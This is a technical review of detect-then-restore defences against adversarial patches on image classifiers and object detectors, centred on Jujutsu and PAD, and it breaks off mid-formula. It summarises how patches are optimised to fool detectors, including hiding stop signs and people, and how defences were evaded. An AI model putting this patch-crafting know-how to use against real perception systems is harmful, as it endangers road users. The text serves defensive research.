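# Detect-then-restore defences against adversarial patches and their latency in real-time perception

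## What an adversarial patch is and what the defence tries to do

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker has chosen to make a computer-vision model produce a wrong output. The patch can be pasted into an image file, but security researchers worry mainly about physical patches, such as a sticker on a table, a poster over a road sign, or a square of cardboard in front of a person's body. The attacker can place a physical patch without access to the camera or the computer that processes its images. Patches are usually in plain view, but a person would still interpret the scene correctly.

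The attacks target two kinds of model. An image classifier returns one label for a whole image, while an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A driving system needs the detector's output because a street contains many objects at once. Much of the early work on patches and defences used classifiers, so its results may not carry over to driving.

Detect-then-restore defences try to undo the attack before anything acts on the model's output. They find the patch, cover it, fill the covered area with plausible content and run the model again on the repaired image. The model needs no retraining, but the repair takes time, which is limited when a car is approaching a pedestrian.

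### The patch formula

Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023), in *Jujutsu*, write the attacked image x' as

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

The attacked image is x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ, where x is the clean image as a list of pixel values, δ holds the patch's pixel values, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The mask m has the same size as x, with a 1 wherever the patch goes and a 0 everywhere else. Suppose a grey image has four pixels, x = (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the patch covers the last two, so m = (0, 0, 1, 1). If δ = (0, 0, 1, 0), the first term is (0.2, 0.4, 0, 0), the second is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the attacked image is (0.2, 0.4, 1, 0). The patch has replaced the original values 0.6 and 0.8, so a defence can only guess them from the remaining pixels.

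Earlier attacks on image models added a change δ to the whole image, x' = x + δ, and kept it too small at each pixel for a person to notice. A patch attacker accepts a visible change in order to set the pixels in a small area to any values. This makes the attack strong, but it leaves most of the image unaltered, and restoration depends on those unaltered pixels.

### Why one patch works on many images

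Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced the patch as a universal attack, one that works on scenes the attacker has never seen. Their method leaves the classifier's weights alone and trains the patch. At each step the procedure takes a random training image, rotates and rescales the current patch at random, and pastes it at a random position. It then computes how the probability of the attacker's chosen label would change with each patch pixel, and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises it. In symbols, the trained patch is

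δ* = argmax over δ of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(δ, x, l, t)) ]

where A pastes the patch into image x at location l after transformation t, ŷ is the chosen label, and E is the average over images, locations and transformations. A pattern that works only against one background, or only when upright, scores badly on that average and does not last.

Brown and colleagues suggest that such patterns exist because a classifier has to give a single label even when the picture contains several items, and so learns to look for the most salient one. The patch is more salient than any real object. In their demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A patch that must work anywhere on any image has to be much larger than one tailored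 to a single picture.

Printing brings further losses. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and cameras add noise, blur and changes of light. Brown and colleagues did not optimise for printable colours, and their sticker fooled a third-party recognition app only when it filled a significant part of the image. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, built these effects into the training. They rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees each way, rescaled it, added noise, varied brightness and contrast, and minimised

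L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj

The term L_nps grows with the distance between each patch colour and the nearest printable one, L_tv penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and L_obj is the detector's highest score for the presence of an object. The weights α and β balance the three.

### What the attacker wants

A targeted attack on a classifier pushes every image towards one label the attacker has chosen, as the toaster sticker does, while an untargeted attack needs only a wrong label. Detectors are harder to fool, and attacks on them can have other aims, such as making an object vanish. YOLO v2, a widely used real-time detector, divides the image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes in each, so the attacker has to keep the object's score below the reporting threshold in all 1,805 boxes.

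In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) hid stop signs from a detector by minimising the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in its output. YOLO v2 missed signs covered by their poster in 85.6% of video frames in the laboratory and 72.5% outdoors. They called this a disappearance attack, but it is now usually called a hiding attack. Thys and colleagues hid people using a printed square patch about 40 cm wide. At a fixed alarm threshold, the detector found 26% of people with the simulated patch over them, against 87% with a patch of random noise. The unpatched figure is 100% by construction, because the detector's own output served as the ground truth. Suppressing the score for whether any object was present worked far better than suppressing the score for "person", which let the detector still find 78% of people.

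An attacker can also make a detector report something that is not there. Eykholt and colleagues had preliminary success with stickers that produced phantom stop signs, and pointed out that such stickers could overwhelm a road-sign detector with false reports. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) calls this an appearing attack and covers stop signs, people and traffic lights. A hiding patch usually sits on the object, so a defence that removes the patch must leave or rebuild enough of the object for the detector to find. An appearing patch has no hidden object behind it, so covering the patch should be most of what the defence needs to do.

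### Five operations

A complete detect-then-restore pipeline has five operations.

1. Localisation estimates which pixels belong to the patch. The result is a mask, in effect the defender's guess at m.
2. The detection decision settles whether the image contains a patch at all. It is a separate matter from localisation, since even a clean image has some region that influences the output most.
3. Masking overwrites the suspected pixels, usually with black or grey, so that they no longer drive the output.
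4. Restoration fills the masked area with plausible content, a task known in image processing as inpainting.
5. The model runs again on the repaired image, and its second answer replaces the first.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows why the fourth operation, restoration, is needed. A patch caused a classifier to label an image "toaster". Masking the patch changed the label to "monitor", which was also wrong because the mask, like the patch, covered part of the object. The classifier gave the correct label, "drumstick", only after restoration. The second operation permits gating, which means running the compute-intensive restoration stage only on images that the second operation flags. Gating reduces computation on clean images, but a patch that isn't flagged reaches the model unchanged.

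Few systems contain all five operations in this order. Jujutsu does, using a saliency map (which shows how strongly each pixel influences the output) for localisation and a test on other images for the decision. *PAD* (2024) locates patches by combining two statistics of the image. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) puts the decision first by checking whether a video frame is consistent with earlier ones. It computes a saliency map only if that check fails, then paints the suspect regions a neutral colour instead of inpainting them.

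The use of saliency to find and remove a patch goes back to *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018), which treats the patch as a watermark to remove. Hayes built two versions of the defence. The first is given the patch's true location and fills the hole using Alexandru Telea's inpainting method, which works inwards from the edge and estimates each missing pixel from known pixels nearby. The second, which Hayes calls blind, has to find the patch itself. It traces the predicted label's score back through the network to the pixels, keeps those with strong influence, closes small gaps between them, drops any region below a minimum area and sets the remaining regions to zero. This works because a patch concentrates influence in one dense cluster, while the influential pixels in natural images lie further apart. The blind version does no inpainting and has no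 separate step to decide whether a patch is present. If no region is large enough, the image passes through unchanged.

On the classifier VGG-19, the blind version neutralised 96% of toaster patches that covered 2% of the image, but only 9% of those that covered a quarter of it. Given the true location and using inpainting, the defence neutralised 66% of the largest patches. At the smallest size, the blind version stopped only 63% of untargeted attacks, a lower share than for targeted ones. Hayes attributes this to untargeted attacks stopping as soon as the label changes, which leaves a weaker trace in the saliency map. VGG-19's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 74.2% to 65.4%. Hayes then defeated his own defence by scattering the same number of altered pixels over a quarter of the image. This removed the dense cluster, and the defence's success rate against one targeted attack dropped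 from 98% to 30%.

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) applies the idea to a related threat, the trojaned model. An attacker tampers with the model's training so that it behaves normally until a secret trigger, such as a flower sticker on a stop sign, appears in view. The trigger need not be optimised like a patch, because the attacker has trained the model to respond to it, but it is also a small region that dominates the output at run time. Februus locates the region with GradCAM, which produces a coarse heat map of the image areas behind a prediction, and covers that region with a box of neutral colour. A generative adversarial network then fills the box. In this kind of network, a generator that produces images is trained against a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Februus uses two discriminators, one for the whole image and one for the filled area.

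Februus applies removal and restoration to every input without first deciding whether it has been attacked, because Doan and colleagues designed it for systems that cannot discard a suspicious image and wait for a better one. Removal alone would be too damaging to apply to every input, since they found that it can reduce accuracy by as much as 10%. With restoration, accuracy on clean images fell by 0.07 to 1.65 percentage points across four datasets, and the success rate of the standard trojan attack fell from 100% to at most 0.25%. A harder variant, whose trigger works only on images of certain people, still succeeded 15% of the time.

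### Other families of defence

Alarm-only detection stops after the second operation. SentiNet, which Chen and colleagues use for comparison, cuts out the salient region, pastes it onto other images and raises an alarm if it misleads the model there too. The system then has no usable answer for the original image, which may be acceptable at a building's entrance but hardly at a road junction.

In adversarial training, the developer adds attacked images to the training data so that the model learns to resist them, and nothing extra has to run when an image arrives. This resistance depends on the attacks used in training. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained a separate model for each patch size in their comparison.

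A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the output. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) presented the first one for patches. For each possible patch position, the method lets every pixel under the patch range from black to white, carries the resulting intervals through the network and checks that the true label still scores highest. Chiang, Ni and colleagues turned to proofs after an attack tailored to Hayes's defence cut its accuracy on patched images from 56% to 13%.

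### How researchers measure success

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the defended model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share on which the attacker gets the result he wanted. *Seeing isn't Believing* counts it in frames for video. A defence can stop a targeted attack without raising robust accuracy, as when masking changed the prediction from "toaster", the attacker's target, to "monitor", which was also wrong. Chiang and colleagues add that measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack may exist, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound.

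In this literature, recall means either the share of attacked images that a defence flags or the share of real objects that an object detector finds. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that the defence treats as attacked. Even a small FPR can be a nuisance on a camera that runs all day. At 30 frames a second, an FPR of 1% means a false alarm about every three seconds on average.

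Evaluating a detector also requires a measure that accounts for wrong boxes. Average precision (AP) combines recall with precision, the share of reported boxes that are right, over all confidence thresholds. The mean AP over object classes is called mAP. Overlap compares the defence's mask with the true mask by dividing the number of pixels in both by the number in at least one. If a patch has 2,500 pixels and the defence marks 3,000, of which 2,000 are correct, the overlap is 2,000 / 3,500, or 0.57.

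A defence whose masks closely overlap the patch does not necessarily protect the detector well. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. NAPGuard produced the most accurate masks, but attacks had the lowest success rate against NutNet, whose masks were only average. They recommend judging a defence by the average precision (AP) of the attacked object. Mask overlap then serves only to check how well the defence locates the patch.

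## Jujutsu: saliency, a transplant test and GAN inpainting

Jujutsu protects an image classifier only from attacks that use a single universal, targeted patch. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, including its weights, and can train the patch on images similar to those the classifier will see. The defender keeps only a set of held-out images secret.

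Jujutsu exploits two properties of an adversarial patch. The patch has to overpower the rest of the image, so it should keep its effect when the defender moves it to a different image. It is also small, so most of the original image remains available for restoration.

### Finding the suspect region

Take the photograph of a drumstick that a patch caused a classifier to label "toaster". Jujutsu records that label and then works out which pixels were responsible for it. If F_j(x) is the classifier's score for label j on image x, the simplest saliency map is the gradient

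M_j(x) = ∂F_j(x) / ∂x

which gives, for each pixel, how fast the score changes as that pixel changes. Raw gradients vary erratically between almost identical inputs, and the resulting map is speckled. Jujutsu therefore uses the method of *SmoothGrad* (2017), which averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image:

M̂_j(x) = (1/n) Σ M_j(x + ε_i), with each ε_i drawn from N(0, σ²)

Each ε_i is a fresh layer of random noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging the copies tends to cancel speckle that differs between them and keeps influence that persists across them. Some noise remains however many copies are averaged. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), the average settles after about 50 to 70 copies, but the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range for an image, and the gradients at those invalid inputs leave noise in the map.

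Natural features such as the drumstick also influence the classifier, so if Jujutsu simply chose the pixel with the highest value, one stray pixel on the drumstick could draw the search away from the patch. To prevent this, an average filter replaces each value in the map with the mean of the 51-by-51-pixel square around it. A lone pixel with a value of 100 in an otherwise blank square falls to 100/2,601, or about 0.04, whereas the middle of a patch whose pixels average 1 stays at about 1. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, the filter is almost exactly as wide as the smallest patch Chen and colleagues used, which covers 5% of the image. In a test with larger patches on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Jujutsu caught 98.35% of the attacked images with the filter and 91.93% without it. An 11-pixel filter caught 93.28%, and a 71-pixel filter did no better than the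 51-pixel one.

Jujutsu then draws a 102×102-pixel box around the highest value left in the map. The box covers about 20% of the image, roughly three times the area of a 7% patch, so it can be somewhat off centre and still contain the whole patch. Enlarging the box from 12% to 30% of the image raised the share of attacks caught from 91.93% to 99.07%, but it also raised the false positive rate on clean images from 0.08% to 7.82%. Robust accuracy fell from 81.88% to 63.13% because the restoration network had to fill in much more of the picture.

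### The transplant test

Every image has a most salient region, so finding one doesn't show that the image was attacked. Jujutsu therefore tests the contents of the suspect box on two images picked at random from 1,000 held-out ones. It computes a saliency map for each image and pastes the contents at the least salient point. (Line 14 of the published pseudocode takes this point from the suspect image's own map, which contradicts the text and looks like a misprint.) If the classifier labels both composites "toaster", Jujutsu treats the drumstick photograph as attacked. Otherwise, it treats the photograph as clean and keeps its original label.

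The test works because a universal patch is trained on many backgrounds. The network's structure explains part of the mechanism. ResNet-50, a common classifier, makes separate predictions at many positions in the image and averages them. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) point out in *PatchGuard* that each local prediction draws on an area of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the image, so a patch placed almost anywhere can affect most of them. The patch also tends to produce extremely large values for the wrong class, and a few such values can dominate an average. In their test on 5,000 ImageNet images, patches covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4%, yet the final label was wrong 99.9% of the time.

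A natural feature has no such advantage. When Brown and colleagues pasted a photograph of a real toaster into other scenes as a control, it produced the label "toaster" far less often than their patch did. In an example from a talk on Jujutsu, Chen and colleagues move part of a sloth bear into the background of a corgi picture, and the classifier still reports a corgi. The piece of bear is no more prominent than the corgi and has not been optimised to outweigh it.

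If the box covers the corgi, the bear becomes the main thing left to classify, and Jujutsu wrongly flags a clean image as attacked. Pasting into the least salient region avoids most of these false alarms. In an ablation that changed only the placement, the FPR was 2.9% with random placement and 1.55% with guided placement, while the share of attacks caught was nearly the same.

Guided placement doesn't help when the box contains an entire object. A small bird can fit inside a 102-pixel square, and the held-out image then shows a complete, recognisable bird after the transplant, so the classifier may well predict "bird" again. This is why the false alarms were concentrated in the two object-recognition datasets, ImageNet and its 10-class subset ImageNette. The transplant test raised no false alarms on photographs of faces, where the box usually holds only part of a face, which is seldom enough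 to identify the same person in another portrait.

Using more held-out images reduces false positives but misses more attacks. With one image, Jujutsu caught 98.79% of attacks at a false positive rate (FPR) of 4.78%. With two it caught 97.58% at 1.76%, and with three 96.40% at 0.82%. These figures include the check described below. Each added image makes it less likely that a natural feature will transfer its label to every image, but also less likely that a patch will.

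### Withdrawing false alarms

Jujutsu restores any image that fails the transplant test. It overwrites a chosen percentage of the pixels in the box, picked at random, and PICNet, an inpainting network built on a generative adversarial network (GAN), fills them in from the surroundings. The classifier then labels the repaired image. For the drumstick photograph, the label changes from "toaster" to "drumstick", which becomes the final output.

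If the repaired image keeps its original label, Jujutsu withdraws the alarm and returns that label. Restoration should remove a patch's effect on the classifier, whereas a clean image should still show the same object. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a Chihuahua. When the dog was transplanted into a picture of a dowitcher, a wading bird, the classifier again predicted "Chihuahua", causing a false alarm. With 25% or 50% of the box masked and refilled, the repaired photograph was still recognisably a Chihuahua, and Jujutsu withdrew the alarm. With 75% or 100% masked, too little of the dog remained, and Jujutsu did not withdraw the false alarm.

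The transplant test alone had a false-positive rate of 3.33%, averaged over all tests. Chen and colleagues report that the restoration check lowers it to 0.5% when half of the box is masked and 0.71% when all of it is, though their half-masking results for the four datasets average 0.42%. At 30 frames a second, a fall from 3.33% to 0.71% means about one false alarm every five seconds instead of one every second.

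If the mask covers too little, enough of the patch survives to produce the attacker's label again, and the check clears an attacked image. At 25% masking, the share of attacks still flagged after the check fell to 53.71% on ImageNet and 18.67% on the scene dataset Place365. The average over the four datasets was about 92% at 50% masking and 95.86% at 100%, almost the same as before the check.

The code page for the 2021 preprint *Turning Your Strength against You* reports results for 1,592 images at both stages. With the patch present, the transplant test flagged 1,576 images. The restoration check wrongly cleared one of these, so recall was 1,575/1,592, or 98.9%. The classifier labelled 1,316 of the repaired images correctly, a robust accuracy of 82.7%. On the same 1,592 images without the patch, the transplant test raised five false alarms, and the restoration check corrected four of them.

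Later work has skipped the transplant and compared only the labels before and after inpainting. Jedi-detect, a baseline in *SpaNN* (2025), locates suspicious areas by their entropy, a measure of how disordered the pixel values are, then inpaints them and reports an attack whenever the label changes.

### Results on four datasets

Chen and colleagues trained square patches covering 5%, 6% and 7% of the image and pasted them at random positions. They left out smaller patches because these did not work universally. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, shrinking the patch to 4% cut the attack's success rate by more than 45%. The classifiers were ResNet-50 for ImageNet and Place365 and the smaller ResNet-18 for the other datasets. Without a defence, the patches succeeded 96.63% of the time on average.

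The table gives results averaged over the three patch sizes. The last two columns are for masking the entire box.

| Dataset | Attacks flagged by transplant test | FPR of transplant test | FPR after restoration check | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 96.94% | 4.02% | 1.74% | 77.47% |
| ImageNette (10 classes) | 99.94% | 8.76% | 0.91% | 95.51% |
| CelebA (307 people) | 87.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 64.56% |
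| Place365 (365 kinds of scene) | 99.06% | 0.52% | 0.20% | 81.39% |
| Average | 95.93% | 3.33% | 0.71% | 79.73% |

The low detection figure for CelebA comes almost entirely from the smallest patch, which Jujutsu flagged only 69.09% of the time. That patch was also the weakest, with a success rate of 83.22%. If its success on each image were independent, it would transfer its label to two held-out images about 69% of the time (0.8322²), very close to the detection rate. The same calculation underestimates detection of the 5% patch on ImageNet, predicting 88% when the measured figure was 93%. Still, it shows that detection depends on how consistently a patch works across images, so a patch that fails on some images is a weaker attack but more likely to evade the transplant test.

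On ImageNet, Jujutsu flagged about 97% of attacked images after both checks but labelled only 77.47% correctly, so nearly one in five ended up with a new label that was also wrong. Recovering the correct label was harder for faces, because PICNet has to reconstruct the features of one particular person.

Robust accuracy here is the share of correct answers lost to the attack that the defence recovers. Chen and colleagues count an image as an adversarial example only if the classifier labelled it correctly before the attack and gave the attacker's label afterwards. Place365 can therefore have a robust accuracy of 81.39% when the undefended classifier is right on only 54.45% of clean images. In their talk, they describe the 79.73% average as matching the accuracy on benign samples, but the two percentages have different denominators.

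The results held up well within this threat model. On six other ImageNet classifiers, robust accuracy ranged from 69.03% to 82.21% and the average FPR was 2.16%. Patches covering 8% to 10% of the image were no harder to handle, because larger patches are more reliably universal and the transplant test catches them more easily. Jujutsu also flagged an average of over 97% when patches were aimed at five different labels, and its detection stage doesn't need to know the attacker's target label.

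### SentiNet and the other rivals

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) moved suspect regions to other images before Jujutsu did. It first divides the image into segments and classifies each one to get a short list of other labels the image might have. It then computes a GradCAM heat map for the predicted label and for each alternative, and subtracts the alternatives' regions from the predicted label's region so that, ideally, only the patch remains. Finally, it overlays the remaining region on 100 clean images and counts how many are then classified with the original image's predicted label.

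A large region could mislead the classifier merely by covering the object underneath. As a control, SentiNet repeats the overlay with random noise in place of the region's contents and records the classifier's average confidence. Confidence should stay fairly high if the noise replaces a real patch, but not if it hides the main object. SentiNet plots both measurements for clean images, fits a curve around them, and flags any new image that falls too far outside it. It needs no examples of attacks to set this boundary.

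In Chou and colleagues' own tests on the classifier VGG-16, SentiNet detected 333 of 338 successful patch attacks, with a false positive rate (FPR) of 4.8%. When Chen and colleagues ran SentiNet against their patches on ImageNet, it detected 73.04% with an FPR of 7.66%, compared with 96.89% and 1.74% for Jujutsu. Chen and colleagues attribute the missed attacks to SentiNet's subtraction step, which deletes the patch if it overlaps a region that also supports another label. Patch size probably contributed too, since the patches in the original SentiNet tests covered about 25% of the image, several times the area of those Chen and colleagues used.

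Local gradient smoothing (LGS) finds dense areas of high gradient and smooths them. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 53.86%, against Jujutsu's 77.47%, and its false positive rate was 12.14% because natural detail can also trigger the smoothing. Chen and colleagues also tested Februus, a trojan defence that removes and repaints a region of every input, on a large set of faces. Februus recovered 0.2% of patched images, and Jujutsu recovered 37.26%. Jujutsu's result was limited by its PICNet, which they had time to train for only a week on a small subset of the data.

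PatchGuard scored a robust accuracy of 11.70% in the comparison, which is not directly comparable with Jujutsu's 77.47%. PatchGuard restricts each local prediction to a small part of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only a few predictions, and then masks those with abnormally large values. Its 11.70% is a proven lower bound for any patch up to a stated size, wherever the attacker puts it and whatever wrong answer it targets. Jujutsu's 77.47% is the share of images it recovered from particular targeted patches that had been trained without regard to the defence. The 44.67% listed as PatchGuard's FPR reflects the accuracy on clean images that the network loses by using only small areas, rather than a false-alarm rate in the usual sense.

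Independent comparisons have been less favourable to Jujutsu. *Jedi*, a later defence that finds patches by their entropy, reports recovering up to 94% of successful attacks, against 75% for LGS and 65% for Jujutsu, whereas Chen and colleagues found that Jujutsu outperformed LGS. *Anomaly Unveiled* (2024) puts Jujutsu's robust accuracy at 60% and LGS's at 53.86%. The LGS figure matches Chen and colleagues' to two decimal places, so it may have been copied rather than measured again. All three comparisons come from work proposing a competing defence, so 77.47% is best treated as Jujutsu's result under conditions its designers chose.

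### Outside the assumed attack

The transplant test is unreliable against untargeted attacks because the patch may produce one label on the original image and another on a held-out image, and Jujutsu treats an image as clean when the labels differ. Chen and colleagues tried dropping the test and sending every image to restoration. Robust accuracy was 55.15%, partly because the box located the patch in only about 68% of cases. Without the test to screen out clean images, the FPR rose to 44%. In the talk, they list untargeted attacks as a case that Jujutsu doesn't handle.

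Jujutsu is better at detecting images with several patches than at repairing them. Chen and colleagues extended it to find and fill regions one at a time until the next suspect region no longer transfers its label. It still flagged over 96% of images with two or three patches, but robust accuracy was 73.11% with two and 46.98% with three.

The box also relies on an assumption about the patch's shape. Jujutsu averaged 78.3% robust accuracy against long patches of 36 by 96 pixels, but Chen and colleagues had given it a rectangular box, assuming that the defender knows the shape in advance. They suggest running boxes of several shapes and raising an alarm if any of them transfers its label, but leave this to future work.

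There is little physical-world evidence for Jujutsu. Chen and colleagues printed the patch of Brown and colleagues, laid it beside an iPhone and filmed about 430 frames with the patch and a similar number without it. The patch fooled the classifier in 80% of the frames containing it. With half of the box masked, Jujutsu reached 95.32% robust accuracy and an FPR of 2.99%. These figures are good, but they come from successive frames of one phone on one surface, which are nearly identical. The printed patch also filled more of the picture than the digital ones, so Chen and colleagues enlarged the box to 142 pixels a side, about 40% of the area of a 224×224-pixel image. A defender in the field would not know to make that adjustment.

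Jujutsu's most important limit for driving is that it defends image classifiers, while driving perception relies on object detection. Both of its checks compare one label with another, but a detector returns many boxes, and a local patch may leave most of them unchanged. The transplant test could perhaps detect an appearing attack, since a phantom stop sign should also appear in the held-out image. A hiding patch produces no label to transfer, so the defender would have to paste it near a known object in the held-out image and check whether that object vanishes, which is a different test from the one Chen and colleagues evaluated.

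Chou and colleagues also tested SentiNet on an object detector, using cropped photographs of stop signs and a network with a backdoor triggered by a yellow flower on the sign. SentiNet caught 85% of the successful attacks with a false positive rate of 13.1%, which was clearly worse than its results on classifiers. They attributed this to the detector's coarser heat maps, which caused the suspect region to include unrelated parts of the image. *Saliuitl* (2025), a later detect-and-inpaint defence that also relies on the network's internal feature maps, includes object detection in its original evaluation.

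## PAD: two image statistics, segmentation and black fill

Jing, Wang and colleagues designed PAD (Patch-Agnostic Defense) for object detectors, where Jujutsu's comparison of single labels doesn't work. They also avoided saliency maps, which they consider hard to use for precise localisation when a model predicts box coordinates as well as labels. PAD uses only the image's pixels to find regions that appear to come from another source, then blacks them out and passes the result to whatever detector follows.

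The search relies on two properties. An attacker makes a patch separately before adding it to a scene, so its content should have little to do with its surroundings. Jing and colleagues call this semantic independence. The patch may also have gone through a different device or compression method, so its image quality may differ from that of the rest of the picture. They call this spatial heterogeneity. Neither property depends on the appearance, size, shape or number of patches.

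### Mutual information between neighbouring windows

To measure semantic independence, PAD slides a small window across the image and compares it with the windows above, below, left and right of it. The comparison uses mutual information, the amount that one window reveals about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here H(A) is the entropy of window A, which is the uncertainty about a pixel value in it, and H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains once the matching pixel in B is known. The sum runs over all pairs of values, and p(a, b) is the share of positions where A has value a and B has value b. The heat of a window is its average mutual information with its four neighbours, or with two or three at the image edge.

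Suppose a window has four pixels, each black (0) or white (1), with the values (0, 0, 1, 1). If the window above it is also (0, 0, 1, 1), the only pairs of values at matching positions are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and each occurs at half of the positions. The mutual information is 2 × ½ × log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit, so either window fully determines the other. If the window on the left is (0, 1, 0, 1), all four possible pairs occur once, so every logarithm is log₂(¼ / ¼) = 0 and the mutual information is 0 bits. With two neighbours of each kind, the heat is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

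Mutual information measures how well one window predicts another, not how similar they are, so the reversed window (1, 1, 0, 0) would also score 1 bit. A completely black window scores 0 with any neighbour because its pixel values have no uncertainty to remove. A uniform area such as clear sky can therefore score as low as two unrelated textures.

### Recompression and image history

The heterogeneity map depends on how JPEG compression discards detail. JPEG divides an image into small blocks and rewrites each one as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, using the discrete cosine transform. It then divides each pattern's strength F by a step size Q and rounds the result:

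F_q = round(F / Q)

When the software opens the file, it multiplies F_q by Q, but this does not recover the information lost in rounding. Lower quality settings use larger steps and lose more information.

A region of an image changes least when it is recompressed with the same step as before. Suppose a coefficient in the original scene has the value 37 and the camera compresses it with a step of 10. It becomes round(3.7) = 4, which decodes as 40. A coefficient in the patch also starts at 37, but the patch was saved with a step of 12, so it becomes round(3.08) = 3 and decodes as 36. If the defender recompresses the combined picture with a step of 10, the scene's 40 stays the same and the patch's 36 changes to 40. If the step is 12, the 36 stays the same and the 40 changes to 36.

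Image forensics used this effect to expose doctored photographs before PAD did. The defender doesn't know the history of either region, so PAD tries several quality factors Q_r and calculates the squared change in each pixel:

D(x, y, Q_r) = (1/c) Σ [ f(x, y, i) − f_Qr(x, y, i) ]²

where f is the image before recompression, f_Qr is the image afterwards, and the sum runs over the c colour channels. PAD then smooths the map so that ordinary texture has less effect.

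The heterogeneity cue should be strongest when someone has pasted a digital patch into an existing photograph. A printed patch goes through the same lens, sensor and compression as the rest of the scene, so Jing and colleagues accept that its heterogeneity may be weaker and expect semantic independence to matter more.

### Whether a patch scores high or low

A later step in PAD sets everything below a threshold to zero, so PAD can find a patch only if it scores high. The published formulas don't ensure that a patch scores high on either map.

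Jing and colleagues state that weaker correlation with the surroundings means stronger independence, which implies that a patch should have low mutual information with its neighbours. However, they define heat as the mutual information itself, without a minus sign or other inversion. Taken literally, the formula gives an independent patch a low score, so the threshold discards it. The supplement to *PAD* says that shelves full of goods have low semantic independence because adjacent areas are correlated, which fits a heat map that inverts mutual information rather than the printed formula.

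Patches may in fact have high mutual information. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports "abnormally high" values in regions that overlap with patches. It measures dependencies across colour channels in small windows, so this isn't an exact test of PAD's formula. Its defence also looks for outliers instead of assuming that a patch is independent of its surroundings.

Mutual information estimated from small windows can be high even when the windows are unrelated. Suppose a four-pixel window contains four different grey values and its neighbour contains four others. Each pair of values occurs exactly once, so the estimate is log₂[¼ / (¼ × ¼)] = 2 bits, the highest possible for four pixels. When a window has few pixels and many possible values, the estimate rises with the variety of values, which is high in a patch full of sharp detail. If this effect helps PAD's map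 find patches, a detailed background could score high too.

For the recompression map, the sign depends on the quality factor. In the example above, the patch has the larger error at a step of 10 and the smaller error at a step of 12. Jing and colleagues describe both cases but give no rule for combining the maps at different quality factors into the single heat map that PAD uses. Each cue works well alone in their tests, so their implementation presumably resolves the signs. Anyone rebuilding PAD from the formulas would have to determine the signs by experiment.

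### From heat to a mask

The two maps have different ranges, so PAD stretches each one to run from 0 to 255:

H′ = 255 × (H − min H) / (max H − min H)

PAD then takes a weighted sum, H_fuse = r·H′_mi + (1 − r)·H′_cd, where H′_mi is the mutual-information map, H′_cd is the recompression map and r is 0.5. A pixel that scores 200 on one map and 100 on the other gets 150.

PAD sets a separate threshold for each image, because a fixed one would be too strict for some photographs and too lenient for others. It sorts all the fused values and, with p = 0.8, takes the value 80% of the way up the list, interpolating between two neighbouring values if necessary. It then sets everything below that threshold to zero. The drawback is that about a fifth of every image stays nonzero, whether or not it contains a patch. In a 416-by-416-pixel image, that is roughly 34,600 pixels.

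PAD next cleans up the hot area with erosion, which shrinks each region from its edges, and dilation, which expands it. Erosion followed by dilation, called opening, removes isolated specks and thin bridges. The reverse order, called closing, fills small holes. PAD opens the map, closes it and opens it again, using filters two, one and three times a base size of one eightieth of the image's shorter side. If these multiples apply to the filter's width, the last opening erases anything narrower than about 3.75% of the shorter side, or 16 pixels in a 416-pixel image.

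PAD has no separate detection decision, so it relies on this clean-up to remove hot pixels from images that contain no patch. Jing and colleagues observed that these pixels are usually scattered and so disappear, but the clean-up may also remove the hot pixels of a small patch. This could matter on the road, because pedestrians fill a smaller part of high-resolution driving images (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*).

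The remaining hot areas have rough outlines, so PAD uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM) to find exact boundaries. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) trained SAM on more than a billion masks to outline whatever object lies at a given point, including kinds of object it was never trained to name. A large encoder processes the image once, and a small decoder then produces masks for each point. A point on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so the model returns up to three nested masks per point. To segment a whole image automatically, Mintun and colleagues prompted the model with a 32 by 32 grid of points. After they removed duplicates and unreliable masks, about 100 remained per image.

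PAD compares each of these masks with the hot area H_p:

IoA = area(mask ∩ H_p) / area(mask)

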